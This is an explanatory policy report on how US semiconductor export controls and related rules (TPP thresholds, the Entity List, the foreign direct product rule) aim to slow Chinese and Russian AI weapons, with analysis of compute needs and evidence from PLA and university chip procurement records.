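# Semiconductor export controls on China and Russia as a means of slowing AI weapons

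## What are AI weapons, and how do export controls on chips work?

Semiconductor export controls bar companies from sending certain computer chips, or the machines and software used to make them, to certain places, users or uses without a government licence. The United States has applied such controls to China on a large scale since October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands have since restricted some chipmaking equipment too. The United States and its allies sharply tightened controls on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and these cover a much wider range of electronics. One stated aim of the policy is to slow the development of weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI).

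The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets out the military case for restricting China, which is that advanced chips train advanced AI models, and those models can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and surveillance technology. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, an analysis for Congress updated in December 2026, also lists the aims of keeping the American lead in chips and AI and slowing China's effort to build its own chip industry. A control could serve one of these aims well and another badly, so whether the controls have worked depends on which aim is being judged.

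### What counts as an AI weapon

No treaty defines an AI weapon. A workable definition is a weapon, or a military system that directs weapons, in which machine learning helps to plan or to find, choose, track or attack targets. (Machine learning is software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written out by a programmer.) The definition is deliberately wide and includes systems in which a person makes the decision to fire.

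The simplest AI weapon is a small attack drone that recognises its target. Its camera sends pictures to an onboard computer, where a model trained on many images of tanks locates the tank in the frame, and the autopilot steers towards it. A human may well have picked the target and launched the drone. Recognition is most useful in the last stretch of the flight, when jamming cuts the radio link and an ordinary remote-controlled drone would miss.

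In a coordinated swarm, the software also lets the drones share what they see, divide a search area or a set of targets among themselves, and change the plan when some of them go down. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are clearly interested in moving towards this. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals, or public invitations to companies to bid for work, that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. One sought a system for controlling more than 80 aircraft at once over distances above 200 miles. Central control of 80 aircraft is not quite a swarm that organises itself, and a request does not show that a working product exists.

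A decision-support system, which carries no explosive, combines data from radars, satellites, drones and intercepted signals into one picture, then proposes targets or courses of action to an officer. Probasco and colleagues give the American Maven Smart System, Israel's Lavender and Gospel, and Ukraine's Delta as existing examples. They also found a PLA request for software that would automatically match intelligence from several sources by the target's location. Many armies want such tools, but the PLA has its own reason, which is to make up for what it sees as weaknesses in its officer corps.

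Simulation for weapons design fits the definition of AI weapons least well, because the finished weapon need not contain any machine learning. Engineers use supercomputers to calculate, for example, the airflow around a very fast missile, and a trained model can replace some of the slow physics calculations so that they can try many more designs. Simulation still belongs in this report because BIS gives weapons design as a reason for the controls, and because it is a long-standing American concern. The Congressional Research Service reports that BIS restricted sales to China's National University of Defense Technology in 2015 over its support for supercomputing programmes and related nuclear activities.

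Chinese leaders describe the modernisation of the PLA as a move from mechanisation, the adoption of modern machinery, through informatisation, the use of networks and data, to "intelligentization", the use of AI throughout weapons, command, targeting and logistics. Probasco and colleagues emphasise the role of information. In their account, the PLA wants to gather vast amounts of data, analyse it quickly, and strike the communication networks, sensors and command posts that hold an enemy's forces together. On that view, decision-support systems matter at least as much as armed drones, though drones get most of the attention. It is hard to judge from public documents how far the PLA has progressed. Most of the procurement requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system, which suggests wide experimentation, but classified projects would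 not appear in such a collection.

### Training a model, running it, and putting it in a weapon

AI models need chips both to be trained and to be run. During training, computers process many examples and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers are right. For a large model, this takes a great many chips working together. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand of Nvidia's H800 chips, which is unusually few. Training produces a file of weights, which anyone who has it can copy. Running the trained model on new data to get an answer is called inference. A single answer takes little computing, but a service that gives millions of them a day takes a lot.

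Large models usually run in data centres, on the same kind of chip that trained them. These chips are AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100 and H200 or the Ascend series from the Chinese company Huawei. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains why one design serves both purposes. Training and running a model both consist mainly of multiplying grids of numbers, and graphics processors (GPUs), which include Nvidia's accelerators, do huge numbers of multiplications at once. A licensing officer who approves a shipment of accelerators for running a shopping assistant is therefore also approving chips that can train a model.

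Data-center AI hardware does not fit in a small drone. NVIDIA rates the main version of the H100 at up to 700 watts and offers it in servers of four or eight. Eight of the chips alone can draw 5.6 kilowatts, about as much as two electric kettles. A drone instead carries an edge module, a small, low-power computer that runs an AI model on the device itself. The model has to be small, but it can run without an outside connection. The main example is NVIDIA's Jetson, which is ordinarily used in robots, cameras and civilian drones. Most of the AI chips that investigators have found in Russian weapons are low-power ones of this kind.

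The four kinds of system need different hardware. Design simulation runs entirely in a data centre. A decision-support system for a headquarters will mostly run there too, though a version for a ship or vehicle needs an onboard computer. The target-recognising drone needs an edge module in every airframe, and its model must first be trained on a larger machine, which may be quite ordinary if the network only has to tell tanks from lorries. Whether a swarm relies more on onboard or ground computers depends on how much of its coordination happens in the air.

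### From classification to licence

Most American commercial exports need no licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Classification*. A California firm that wants to sell a server full of H100s to a buyer abroad, for example, would find out whether it needs one by working through the bureau's *Steps for Using the EAR* (Export Administration Regulations).

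Export control begins with classifying the item. The Commerce Control List describes controlled goods, software and technology by their technical properties and gives each entry a code. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Anything that is subject to the regulations but matches no entry is labeled EAR99. The exporter may classify an item itself, but is responsible for any mistakes. It may also ask BIS for a ruling.

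The exporter then checks the destination. Each entry on the list gives the reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, and for most goods the exporter looks up those reasons on a chart of countries. An X in the relevant box means the sale needs a licence. Some entries instead list the destinations directly.

The firm then has to consider who will receive the server and what they will do with it. Goods that could otherwise be exported freely, including EAR99 goods, can be restricted if the recipient is on a list of forbidden parties or the purpose is forbidden, such as work on weapons of mass destruction. An exporter that knows a violation is about to happen may not go ahead, regardless of the paperwork. American law can restrict help as well as goods. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the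 Washington think tank CSIS, describes an October 2022 rule requiring American citizens and companies to get a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, even where no American product is involved.

If the sale needs a licence, the firm checks whether a standing exception applies. If none does, it applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), where officials judge the application under a review policy set in advance by the regulations. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse the licence unless the applicant can overcome that presumption. Under "case-by-case review", the outcome is open and officials have a good deal of discretion. Which policy applies can matter as much as whether a licence is required. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to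 case-by-case review for sales from the United States to China that meet certain conditions, though the H200 needed a licence both before and after the change.

The checks on user and use are the weak part of the procedure, because they depend on what the seller can find out and on whether anyone can verify it later. They are harder to make in China because of military-civil fusion, the government's policy of making civilian technology and companies serve military needs. Probasco and colleagues attribute part of the PLA's interest in this policy to the trouble China's state defence conglomerates have had in developing AI, which leads the PLA to buy from commercial firms that are better at it. This doesn't show that any particular Chinese company works for the army, but it makes a promise of civilian use hard to rely on, because a cloud provider could serve a bank and a military laboratory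 from the same racks. The Congressional Research Service also reports that BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed users in China. Until 2020, BIS let certain goods go without a licence even to Chinese military companies, provided the use was non-military. By the time of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), officials were citing military-civil fusion among their reasons for controlling advanced chips across the whole country. If nobody can tell who will end up using a chip, the remaining option is to control it by its performance and destination.

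### The Entity List, the foreign direct product rule and the embargoed group

The Entity List is the American list of foreign organisations to which exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published it in February 1997 to warn exporters about parties that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened to include activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, with the Treasury where appropriate, decides which organisations to list. Each entry specifies which goods need a licence and how officials will treat applications. Officials usually refuse them, but when BIS listed SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, it reserved that treatment for technology for the most advanced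 chips and left other applications to case-by-case review.

Nvidia's accelerators are made in Taiwan, and a chip shipped from there to China never enters the United States, so a rule about exports from the United States would not cover it. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods that companies make abroad with American technology or tools. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign chip can come under American law if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, such as a circuit-design program, or if it comes from a factory where a piece of essential equipment, such as a testing machine, is itself the product of American technology. Nearly all advanced chip factories use such equipment, so the rule covers nearly all the world's advanced chips.

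That alone does not mean a licence is needed. The rule has several versions, each with its own list of goods and its own destinations or users. The advanced computing version applies to powerful chips and the computers that contain them. The version for Russia and Belarus covers everything on the Commerce Control List and further goods from supplementary lists, including ordinary electronics. CSIS found that no American ally has a meaningful equivalent, which helps explain why Washington relies on the rule so heavily, and perhaps also why allies find it irritating.

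The rules on AI chips often identify restricted destinations using Group D:5 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Country Groups*, which lists countries under an American arms embargo. The State Department decides which countries are embargoed, and BIS copies its list. The group includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as well as countries such as Haiti and Somalia that are not suspected of building large AI models. The restrictions also apply to companies headquartered in these countries, even when they buy from elsewhere. For example, the rules on advanced chips treat a Singapore firm with a parent company in Beijing much like a buyer in China.

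### How the rules measure a chip

A control by power needs a number. American rules use total processing performance (TPP), which Del Sozzo and colleagues write as

TPP = 2 × MAC × *b*

where MAC is the number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can perform in a second, in trillions, and *b* is the bit length of the numbers it works on. One such step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations, hence the 2. Put more simply, TPP is trillions of operations per second times bit length. The multiplication by bit length is there because a chip gets through short, coarse numbers faster than long, precise ones, and a bare count of operations would make the same chip look weak or strong depending on the format. If a chip handles several formats, the highest result counts.

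There is a trap in the published figures. Many accelerators can skip part of the work when at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero, a pattern known as sparsity, and manufacturers like to advertise the doubled speed that results. TPP counts only "dense" operations, without that shortcut. For the H100, NVIDIA advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and a footnote to the datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) explains that the speeds in question are half as high without sparsity. The dense figure is therefore 1,979 trillion, and

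1,979 × 8 = 15,832

or about 15,800. Other formats give the following.

| Format | Advertised speed (trillions of operations a second) | Dense speed | Speed × bit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 3,958 | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| 16-bit | 1,979 | 989.5 | 15,832 |
| 64-bit | 67 | 67 | 4,288 |

The 8-bit and 16-bit results match because halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed. The 64-bit result, which matters for traditional physics simulation, is much lower and doesn't affect the chip's rating. The H100's rating of 15,800 is more than three times the 4,800 threshold, which is enough by itself to put a chip in the strictest category of control.

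TPP is a crude measure because it ignores how much memory an accelerator has and how fast data can move in and out of it. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider both particularly relevant to AI, and BIS has supplemented TPP with other limits over the years. For weapons, its larger limitation is that an edge module can fall far below the threshold. A participant on Nvidia's developer forum calculated that the graphics processor in a 32-gigabyte Jetson AGX Orin performs about 54 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second. That gives it a TPP of roughly 430, about a thirty-seventh of the H100's and less than a tenth of the 4,800 threshold. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover a great deal of civilian electronics. TPP controls can therefore affect a target-recognising drone only by restricting the machines that train its model. To keep the module itself out of the drone, a government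 has to rely on controls based on destination, user and use.

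## Why would cutting off chips slow AI weapons?

The argument for the controls has five premises.

1. Important AI weapons need advanced chips, either to build them or to run them.
2. The military in question depends on foreign suppliers for those chips.
3. The supplying countries can actually deny them.
4. Denial delays the weapons by a useful length of time.
5. The delay is worth what it costs.

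Each premise is an empirical claim that can hold for one weapon or country and fail for another. For example, China might depend on foreign suppliers for data-centre accelerators but not at all for the chips that guide its missiles. If premise 1 fails for a weapon, the other four don't matter for that weapon, because even a perfectly enforced ban on chips it doesn't use won't slow it down.

### What each kind of weapon needs

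Premise 1 looks weakest for small attack drones. Ukraine has taken publicly available AI models and trained them further on classified battlefield data, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025), which summarises a report by the scholar Kateryna Bondar. With this software, it often takes only one or two drones to destroy a target instead of eight or nine, a large military gain that requires no data-centre chips on board. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes models small enough to run on cheap onboard chips, and recognition software that can lock on to a target up to two kilometres away.

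A rough calculation shows how little computing this takes. Suppose a compact target detector performs 30 billion operations to examine one picture. At 30 pictures a second, it needs 0.9 trillion operations a second, which is well within the capacity of an edge module. Training takes about three times as many operations per picture, because the computer must also calculate how to correct the weights.

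By comparison, a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, learns from text cut into word fragments called tokens. As a common rule of thumb, training one takes six operations per weight per token. The figures below are round assumptions and don't describe any particular military system. They also assume that an H100 reaches 40 per cent of its dense 16-bit speed in practice, or roughly 400 trillion operations a second.

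| | Target detector | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed size | 30 billion operations per picture | 100 billion weights |
| Assumed training data | 100,000 pictures, each used 100 times | 10 trillion tokens |
| Training computation | 9 × 10¹⁷ operations | 6 × 10²⁴ operations |
| Time on one H100 | about 40 minutes | about 480 years |
| Time on 2,000 H100s | a second or so | about three months |

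Training the language model takes more than six million times as much computation as training the detector. On hardware a twentieth as fast as an H100, training the detector would still take only about 13 hours. Even if the assumptions were wrong by a factor of ten, the drone maker would have little need for a restricted accelerator. Collecting and labelling the pictures is probably harder than the training.

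Swarming doesn't seem to change this much, at least on board the aircraft. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) reports that the American company Shield AI lists a hardware requirement of 100 trillion operations a second for autonomy on its V-BAT, a drone capable of swarming. If those are 8-bit operations, as is usual for such figures, the chip's TPP is at most 800, a sixth of the 4,800 threshold. Chips for this job have to be small and use little power, so they are largely the same chips used in civilian robots. Accelerators could matter before deployment, because teaching drones to cooperate may take a great deal of simulated practice in a data centre, though how much is hard to tell from outside.

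Some analysts expect better chips to produce better autonomous weapons. Federico Mantellassi of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy argued this in the South China Morning Post's *New US export limits on AI chips won’t affect PLA immediately*, published when Washington tightened the rules in October 2023. The argument is plausible at the margin, since a faster onboard chip can run a larger model. In the same article, Zhou Chenming, a researcher at a Beijing military think tank, said that the PLA's weapons in service mostly use chips from the 45- and 28-nanometre generations, which are well over a decade old, and do not need an H100. Zhou may have reasons to play down the controls. Weapons in service also reflect design decisions made years ago, so they are a poor guide to what the next generation will need.

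Supporting commanders' decisions requires advanced computing, according to Bresnick (2026) in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, as do combining sensor feeds and training and running large language models. Bresnick argues for tighter controls but acknowledges that several military applications, particularly those that use computer vision, do not necessarily require advanced chips. He concludes that stricter controls would not imperil all of China's military AI. This admission is somewhat more credible because he also co-wrote the study of PLA procurement and has no obvious motive to weaken his own case.

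He does not say how much computing each task takes, and sensor fusion is a very broad category. It includes a drone combining data from its camera and a motion sensor, which an edge module can handle. It also includes a headquarters combining data from the radars, satellites and intercepted signals of a whole theatre of war, which may need a data centre, particularly if its staff want answers within seconds and a language model to summarise them.

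Export controls that let some chips through could seriously hamper the training of language models while barely limiting their use. At 8 bits a weight, the model in the table takes up 100 gigabytes, more than three times the memory of the 32-gigabyte Jetson. One server with eight accelerators can hold it, so 100 smuggled accelerators could run the model in a dozen headquarters, but they would need nearly five years to train it.

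The PLA also does not need to train models itself. Bresnick reports that DeepSeek, whose developers train its models on American hardware, appears repeatedly in PLA procurement documents. An army that adopts a commercial model benefits from the computing used to train it without buying the chips. For decision support, premise 1 is therefore most convincing when applied to the data centres of civilian companies rather than to the military itself. Controls can only affect models that those companies have yet to train, since nobody can recall weights already in circulation.

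Simulation for weapons design falls somewhere in between. In its October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security pointed to the large amounts of data and computation needed to model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles. More computing clearly helps, but China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, decades before anyone sold an AI accelerator, and traditional physics codes run on general-purpose processors. A design office with fewer chips can still design a missile, though it will test fewer variants or wait longer for each result. Even so, the PLA sought Nvidia chips for units that work on nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and war games, according to a New York Times report cited by the Washington think tank FDD (2026).

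Premise 1 therefore holds well for training the large models behind decision support, and it holds for simulation in that advanced chips make it faster. It is close to false for recognising tanks from a drone's camera, if "advanced chips" means data-centre accelerators. The drone still needs an edge module, a modern chip that a country may be unable to make. For Russia, the argument has to start from this cheaper module, and premise 3 becomes the difficult one because sellers supply the same module to robot and camera makers worldwide.

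### Why the controls cover a whole country

The Bureau of Industry and Security's reasons for the October 2022 rule fit this pattern fairly well. Officials wrote that China was using advanced computing to improve the speed and accuracy of its military decision-making, planning and logistics. They also cited autonomous military systems, with examples from radar, signals intelligence, jamming and "cognitive" electronic warfare, in which software learns to recognise and counter unfamiliar signals. Other uses they listed were the surveillance of citizens and the design and testing of weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles (which fly at more than five times the speed of sound). The examples do not include small attack drones.

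The first performance limits also targeted chips meant to be linked together in data centres and supercomputers. Gregory Allen explained in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (October 2022) that the limits covered a chip only if it was both very powerful and very fast at exchanging data with other chips. Powerful chips designed to work alone, such as those in games consoles, could still be exported to China.

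All of these purposes except surveillance are military, yet the rule restricts sales to every buyer in China, including online shops and hospitals. To explain this, Allen first points to military-civil fusion. If civilian companies must share what they have with the armed forces, selling a chip only to civilians does not keep it out of military hands. The government must then either accept some military use or end the sales altogether. In Allen's reading, the United States had tried for years to avoid that choice, and in October 2022 the Biden administration chose to end the sales. Even an American company with a data centre in China could no longer buy the best chips for it.

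Allen supports this with a case in which a narrower ban failed. In 2015, the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors directly to the National University of Defense Technology and similar centres. Shell companies then bought the processors and passed them on, and the university used them to build new world-leading supercomputers.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, military-civil fusion weakened its earlier controls on help from American citizens and companies. Those controls generally applied only when the person knew that the work contributed to a forbidden use, so an engineer who honestly did not know where a chip would end up did not violate them. The October 2022 rule therefore required a licence for certain support to advanced chipmaking even when the engineer could not determine the exact end use.

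This argument depends only on outsiders being unable to tell which Chinese companies work for the PLA, which is easier to believe than that all of them do. The Xeon case is less decisive than it first appears, though, because shell companies defeated the 2015 ban, and shell companies in a third country can also defeat a ban on the whole of China. But a country-wide rule makes violations easier to investigate. An official who finds a restricted chip in a Chinese data centre no longer has to prove that its user is military, as the narrow rule required, because the chip's presence in China without a licence is enough to start an investigation.

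A second reason for covering the whole country follows from how the PLA obtains its models. Even if inspectors could verify perfectly that a civilian laboratory's chips never ran a military program, the laboratory could use them to train a language model and publish the weights, which the PLA could then download. A ban on military use of the chips would not prevent this, so a government that wants to affect the model has to restrict the laboratory itself. This makes the case for country-wide controls stronger than dishonest buyers alone would, but it also means that the controls work by holding back a large civilian industry, which harms both sides.

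### Are chips the scarce ingredient?

Even if a weapon needs advanced chips, export controls may not leave its developers short of them. Rakesh Kumar, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois, rejects the military argument for the controls on roughly this ground. *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (Kumar, 2025) argues that advanced chips simply make AI cheaper, because a developer needs fewer of them and less electricity to do the same work. A country without the best chips can use more of the weaker ones, write more efficient software, connect the chips more cleverly and build more power stations. Kumar adds that chips are only part of the cost of an AI system, and that China has an advantage in several other parts, including engineering, data and energy.

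The arithmetic partly supports his argument. With chips a fifth as fast, the training run in the table would take 15 months instead of three, or need 10,000 chips instead of 2,000 to finish in the same time. In practice it would need more than 10,000, because linking more chips together wastes some of their speed. But a government that badly wants the model can still afford it. Kumar expects China to accept higher initial costs, especially for military and strategic technology.

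His argument assumes, however, that buyers can get as many of the weaker chips as they will pay for. If China's factories can make only a limited number, and foreign suppliers aren't allowed to make up the difference, then a project that buys more chips leaves fewer for others. In a shortage, the PLA can outbid or overrule civilian users, so it might be the last buyer in the country to go without. The controls would then affect it mainly by worsening the commercial models it adopts.

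Another objection is that military AI is held back by shortages of things other than chips. Anyone could download the Ukrainian models, but engineers had to retrain them on classified footage to make them useful in battle. An army that is not at war has much less of this footage. It also needs officers who know when to trust a system and units that have practised with it. Besides the weaknesses in the PLA's officer corps, Bresnick reports that some Chinese strategists worry its chain of command could be too slow for a fast-moving conflict. Slow approval would limit the benefit of software that proposes targets within seconds.

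This objection is hard to combine with Kumar's. If China has plenty of data and engineers, chips are more likely to be what holds it back, so controls on them have more effect. If the PLA instead lacks combat data and trained officers, extra chips would help it less, so denying them would have less effect.

But the shortage of combat data and trained officers does not hold back every kind of military AI. Simulating a missile's flight takes no combat footage and very few trained troops, and a language model that sorts intercepted messages can learn most of what it needs from ordinary text. Combat data and trained officers probably matter more than chips for target recognition, while chips matter more for large general models.

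### Denying a weapon, delaying it and staying ahead

People who say the controls "work" or "have failed" often have different aims in mind. Denial means the other side never gets the weapon. Delay means it gets the weapon later than it otherwise would. A relative lead means one's own side stays ahead, whatever the other side has.

American officials have pursued more than one of these aims. Steinfeld recounts in *Chips, China and Choke Points* that in September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said export controls could impose costs on adversaries and, over time, degrade their battlefield capabilities. Allen saw a change of aim in the rules on chipmaking tools issued a few weeks later. The traditional policy had been to keep the United States two generations ahead of China in chip technology. The new rules sought to push China's capability below the level it had already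 reached. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, a note in the American Journal of International Law, describes two interests, keeping the American advantage and preventing adversaries from equalling it.

Export controls can fail to deny China a weapon but still delay it and widen the American lead. Suppose that without controls the United States would field a system in 2028 and China would field its own in 2029, and that controls hold China back until 2031. Denial has failed, but China has been delayed by two years and the American lead has grown from one year to three. If the controls also cost American chip companies so much revenue that the American system slips to 2029, the delay is still two years, but the lead grows only from one year to two. A new Chinese chip or a captured Chinese drone disproves a claim of denial, but it provides almost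 no evidence about the delay or the lead. Measuring those requires an estimate of what would have happened without the controls.

A lead in computing also helps more with some weapons than with others. More computing generally makes a large language model better, so a country with ten times as much can expect some advantage. A target detector needs a modest fixed amount, and once both sides have that, extra computing gives little advantage.

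Few defenders of the controls now promise more than delay. Bresnick calls them a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time, which he wants the American military to use to experiment with AI and to protect its forces against Chinese sensing and surveillance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. This suggests that withholding them could delay China's gains in computing power by two or three years. The delay in weapons would depend on how much each weapon relies on that computing power, and drones may hardly rely on it at all.

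The December 2024 controls restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI accelerators depend on, and additional chipmaking equipment, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. Jennifer Kavanagh, director of military analysis at Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, raised a serious objection based on timing. She said the controls would not stop technologies already on track for 2027, the year by which American intelligence agencies believe Xi Jinping has ordered the PLA to be ready for an operation against Taiwan. She thought the main target was probably capabilities that would be ready in 2035.

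Her point is hard to answer for weapons that were close to completion, because their designers had already chosen the chips and China had stockpiled foreign ones. Andrei Chang of the magazine Kanwa Asian Defence told the South China Morning Post in 2023 that the stockpile was one reason to expect no effect on the PLA's equipment for two or three years. Software can change faster than a ship or a missile, so the chips available in 2026 might still affect how good a model a decision-support system runs in 2027. For most hardware, though, any effect would come in the 2030s, and only if the weapons of that decade depend on large amounts of computing and China still cannot make enough of the chips itself.

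## Does the Chinese military use American chips?

Premise 2 in the argument for the controls is that the military depends on foreign suppliers for its chips. For China, the best public evidence comes from the PLA's procurement notices. The PLA buys a good deal of equipment by open tender, and its units often publish both the requests and the winning bids. Several research groups have searched these notices for American chips, and all have found some. The notices alone don't prove dependence, because an army can want a chip, and even get it, without depending on it.

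American chips can help the PLA in two ways. It can obtain the chips and run its own software on them, or it can adopt a model that a civilian company trained on them. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), by McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats the two separately. CSET also published the procurement study by Probasco and colleagues. A purchase usually leaves a record that names the chip, but when a unit adopts a model there may be no record of the hardware it was trained on, so nearly everything researchers have counted concerns purchases.

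### The army as a customer

In CSET's February 2026 study, Probasco and colleagues left most requests for semiconductors to later work and reported only that PLA units had sought chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD. In the April article, McFaul and Bresnick reported finding hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware made between 2023 and 2026, and described a few of them.

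In May 2025, a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to use with two Chinese language models, DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. The chips were for research on modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, which probably means working out how an object shows up on radar and heat-seeking sensors. In July 2025, another buyer asked for a server with H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". McFaul and Bresnick suggest that this could include modelling weapons, but the phrase is vague and could cover many other uses.

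Some units would rather rent computing time than buy chips. In July 2024, one sought 10 million core hours on a supercomputer (a core hour is one processor core working for an hour) from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. The job would take about six weeks on 10,000 cores, which makes it a serious computing project but not an enormous one. The winning supplier would have kept the chips, so nobody would have had to ship them to a military address.

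Outsiders cannot easily check CSET's sources. Probasco and colleagues say that the notices in their study are no longer online and that they withhold references because the material is sensitive. It therefore helps that others have run their own searches.

The largest study comes from WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. WireScreen (2026) examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which more than 540 name a particular accelerator. The buyers came from every major branch of the PLA. WireScreen studied twenty deals in detail and found a network of 374 companies behind them. The Wire China, a news site, reported that nearly half of the requests for specific models were for Nvidia's A100 and the A800, a version of the A100 that Nvidia slowed down for China.

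The total does not represent 540 smuggling attempts, because the period begins more than three years before the October 2022 controls, and Nvidia could lawfully sell the A800 to most Chinese customers for about a year after them. Some of the uses also have little to do with AI. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls* describes a military cybersecurity unit that wanted A100 servers to run hashcat, a program that cracks passwords by trying enormous numbers of guesses, without machine learning.

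After the controls took effect, Chinese military customers relied increasingly on middlemen, shell companies and rented computing, according to Costello's (2026) WireScreen study, *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*. Costello, a former White House cybersecurity official, concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not stop the PLA from getting the chips.

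That conclusion depends on deliveries. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* points out that the records include suppliers' agreements to provide chips on the military's terms but not the final handover. Costello's claim that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military is therefore too strong. An agreement to supply is better evidence than a request, because a company would not normally promise something it had no hope of finding. But a supplier that fails to find an H100 may deliver late, offer a substitute or drop out. The Wire China gave a similar warning about its own comparison of procurement awards with Nvidia's directory of Chinese partners.

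Six years of requests suggest that some succeeded, since buyers who never got the chips would presumably have changed their specifications. But units could also have repeated requests because earlier ones failed. It would be surprising if the PLA had received none of these chips, but the public records can't show whether it received a tenth of them or nearly all.

### Universities and state laboratories

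Universities leave more detailed records, often with prices. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (July 2026), by C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, covers contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. In that period, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million). Regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the deals. The chips were often part of large orders for many different products, which makes them hard for American officials to spot.

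C4ADS argues that these buyers use their academic status to justify imports and obscure their ties to military and intelligence bodies. Its published examples do not prove this. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, awarded a contract for four A100s to be used in a communications management platform. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, and had not yet awarded the contract. C4ADS is suspicious because the university has supplied a ship-design institute that belongs to a state-owned defence manufacturer. The connection is real, but a maritime university could easily want computers for a container terminal. C4ADS also took some of its information from WireScreen, so the two studies are not fully independent.

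Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an has much closer military ties. It does research related to military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on the Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 it bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan, or about $130,000, according to a Reuters investigation that AsiaOne published as *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). Reuters found the purchase on the university's website. The chips were for the management school. This makes no legal difference because the listing covers the whole university, but two chips for a management school are weak evidence of military use.

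The university rented many more chips than it bought: at least 56, compared with two. In January, its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts for servers with eight H200s each. The work included fine-tuning, which means adjusting a finished model for a particular job, and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. In April, another institute at the university rented at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and the flow of fluids. Such simulations are used to design missiles and aircraft, including civilian airliners, as well as bridges. Some smaller rentals made up the rest.

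Price may explain the choice to rent. One of the January contracts cost 441,700 yuan, or a little under 7,900 yuan per chip per month. At that rate, the price of one purchased H200 would pay for about four and a half years of rental. The comparison is rough because the purchase may have included other equipment, but a researcher with a seven-month project has little reason to buy.

Reuters learned little about where the chips came from. Both H200 rentals date from the month Washington opened its licensing route for that chip, so the servers probably contained chips that Nvidia had shipped earlier. The two H200s bought in October could have first been sold under license to another buyer. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of chips from the H200's Hopper family to China in the third quarter of 2026, before it stopped shipping them, according to *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s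 most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026).

Tsinghua University, one of China's leading centres for AI research, also awarded contracts for A100s, H100s and RTX 5090 graphics cards between November 2025 and May 2026, according to WireScreen's *Deep Learning* (2026), a study of 54 procurement records. Tsinghua has ties to the defence establishment, but it also does a great deal of civilian research, and the chip models alone do not show whether the chips were for military or civilian work.

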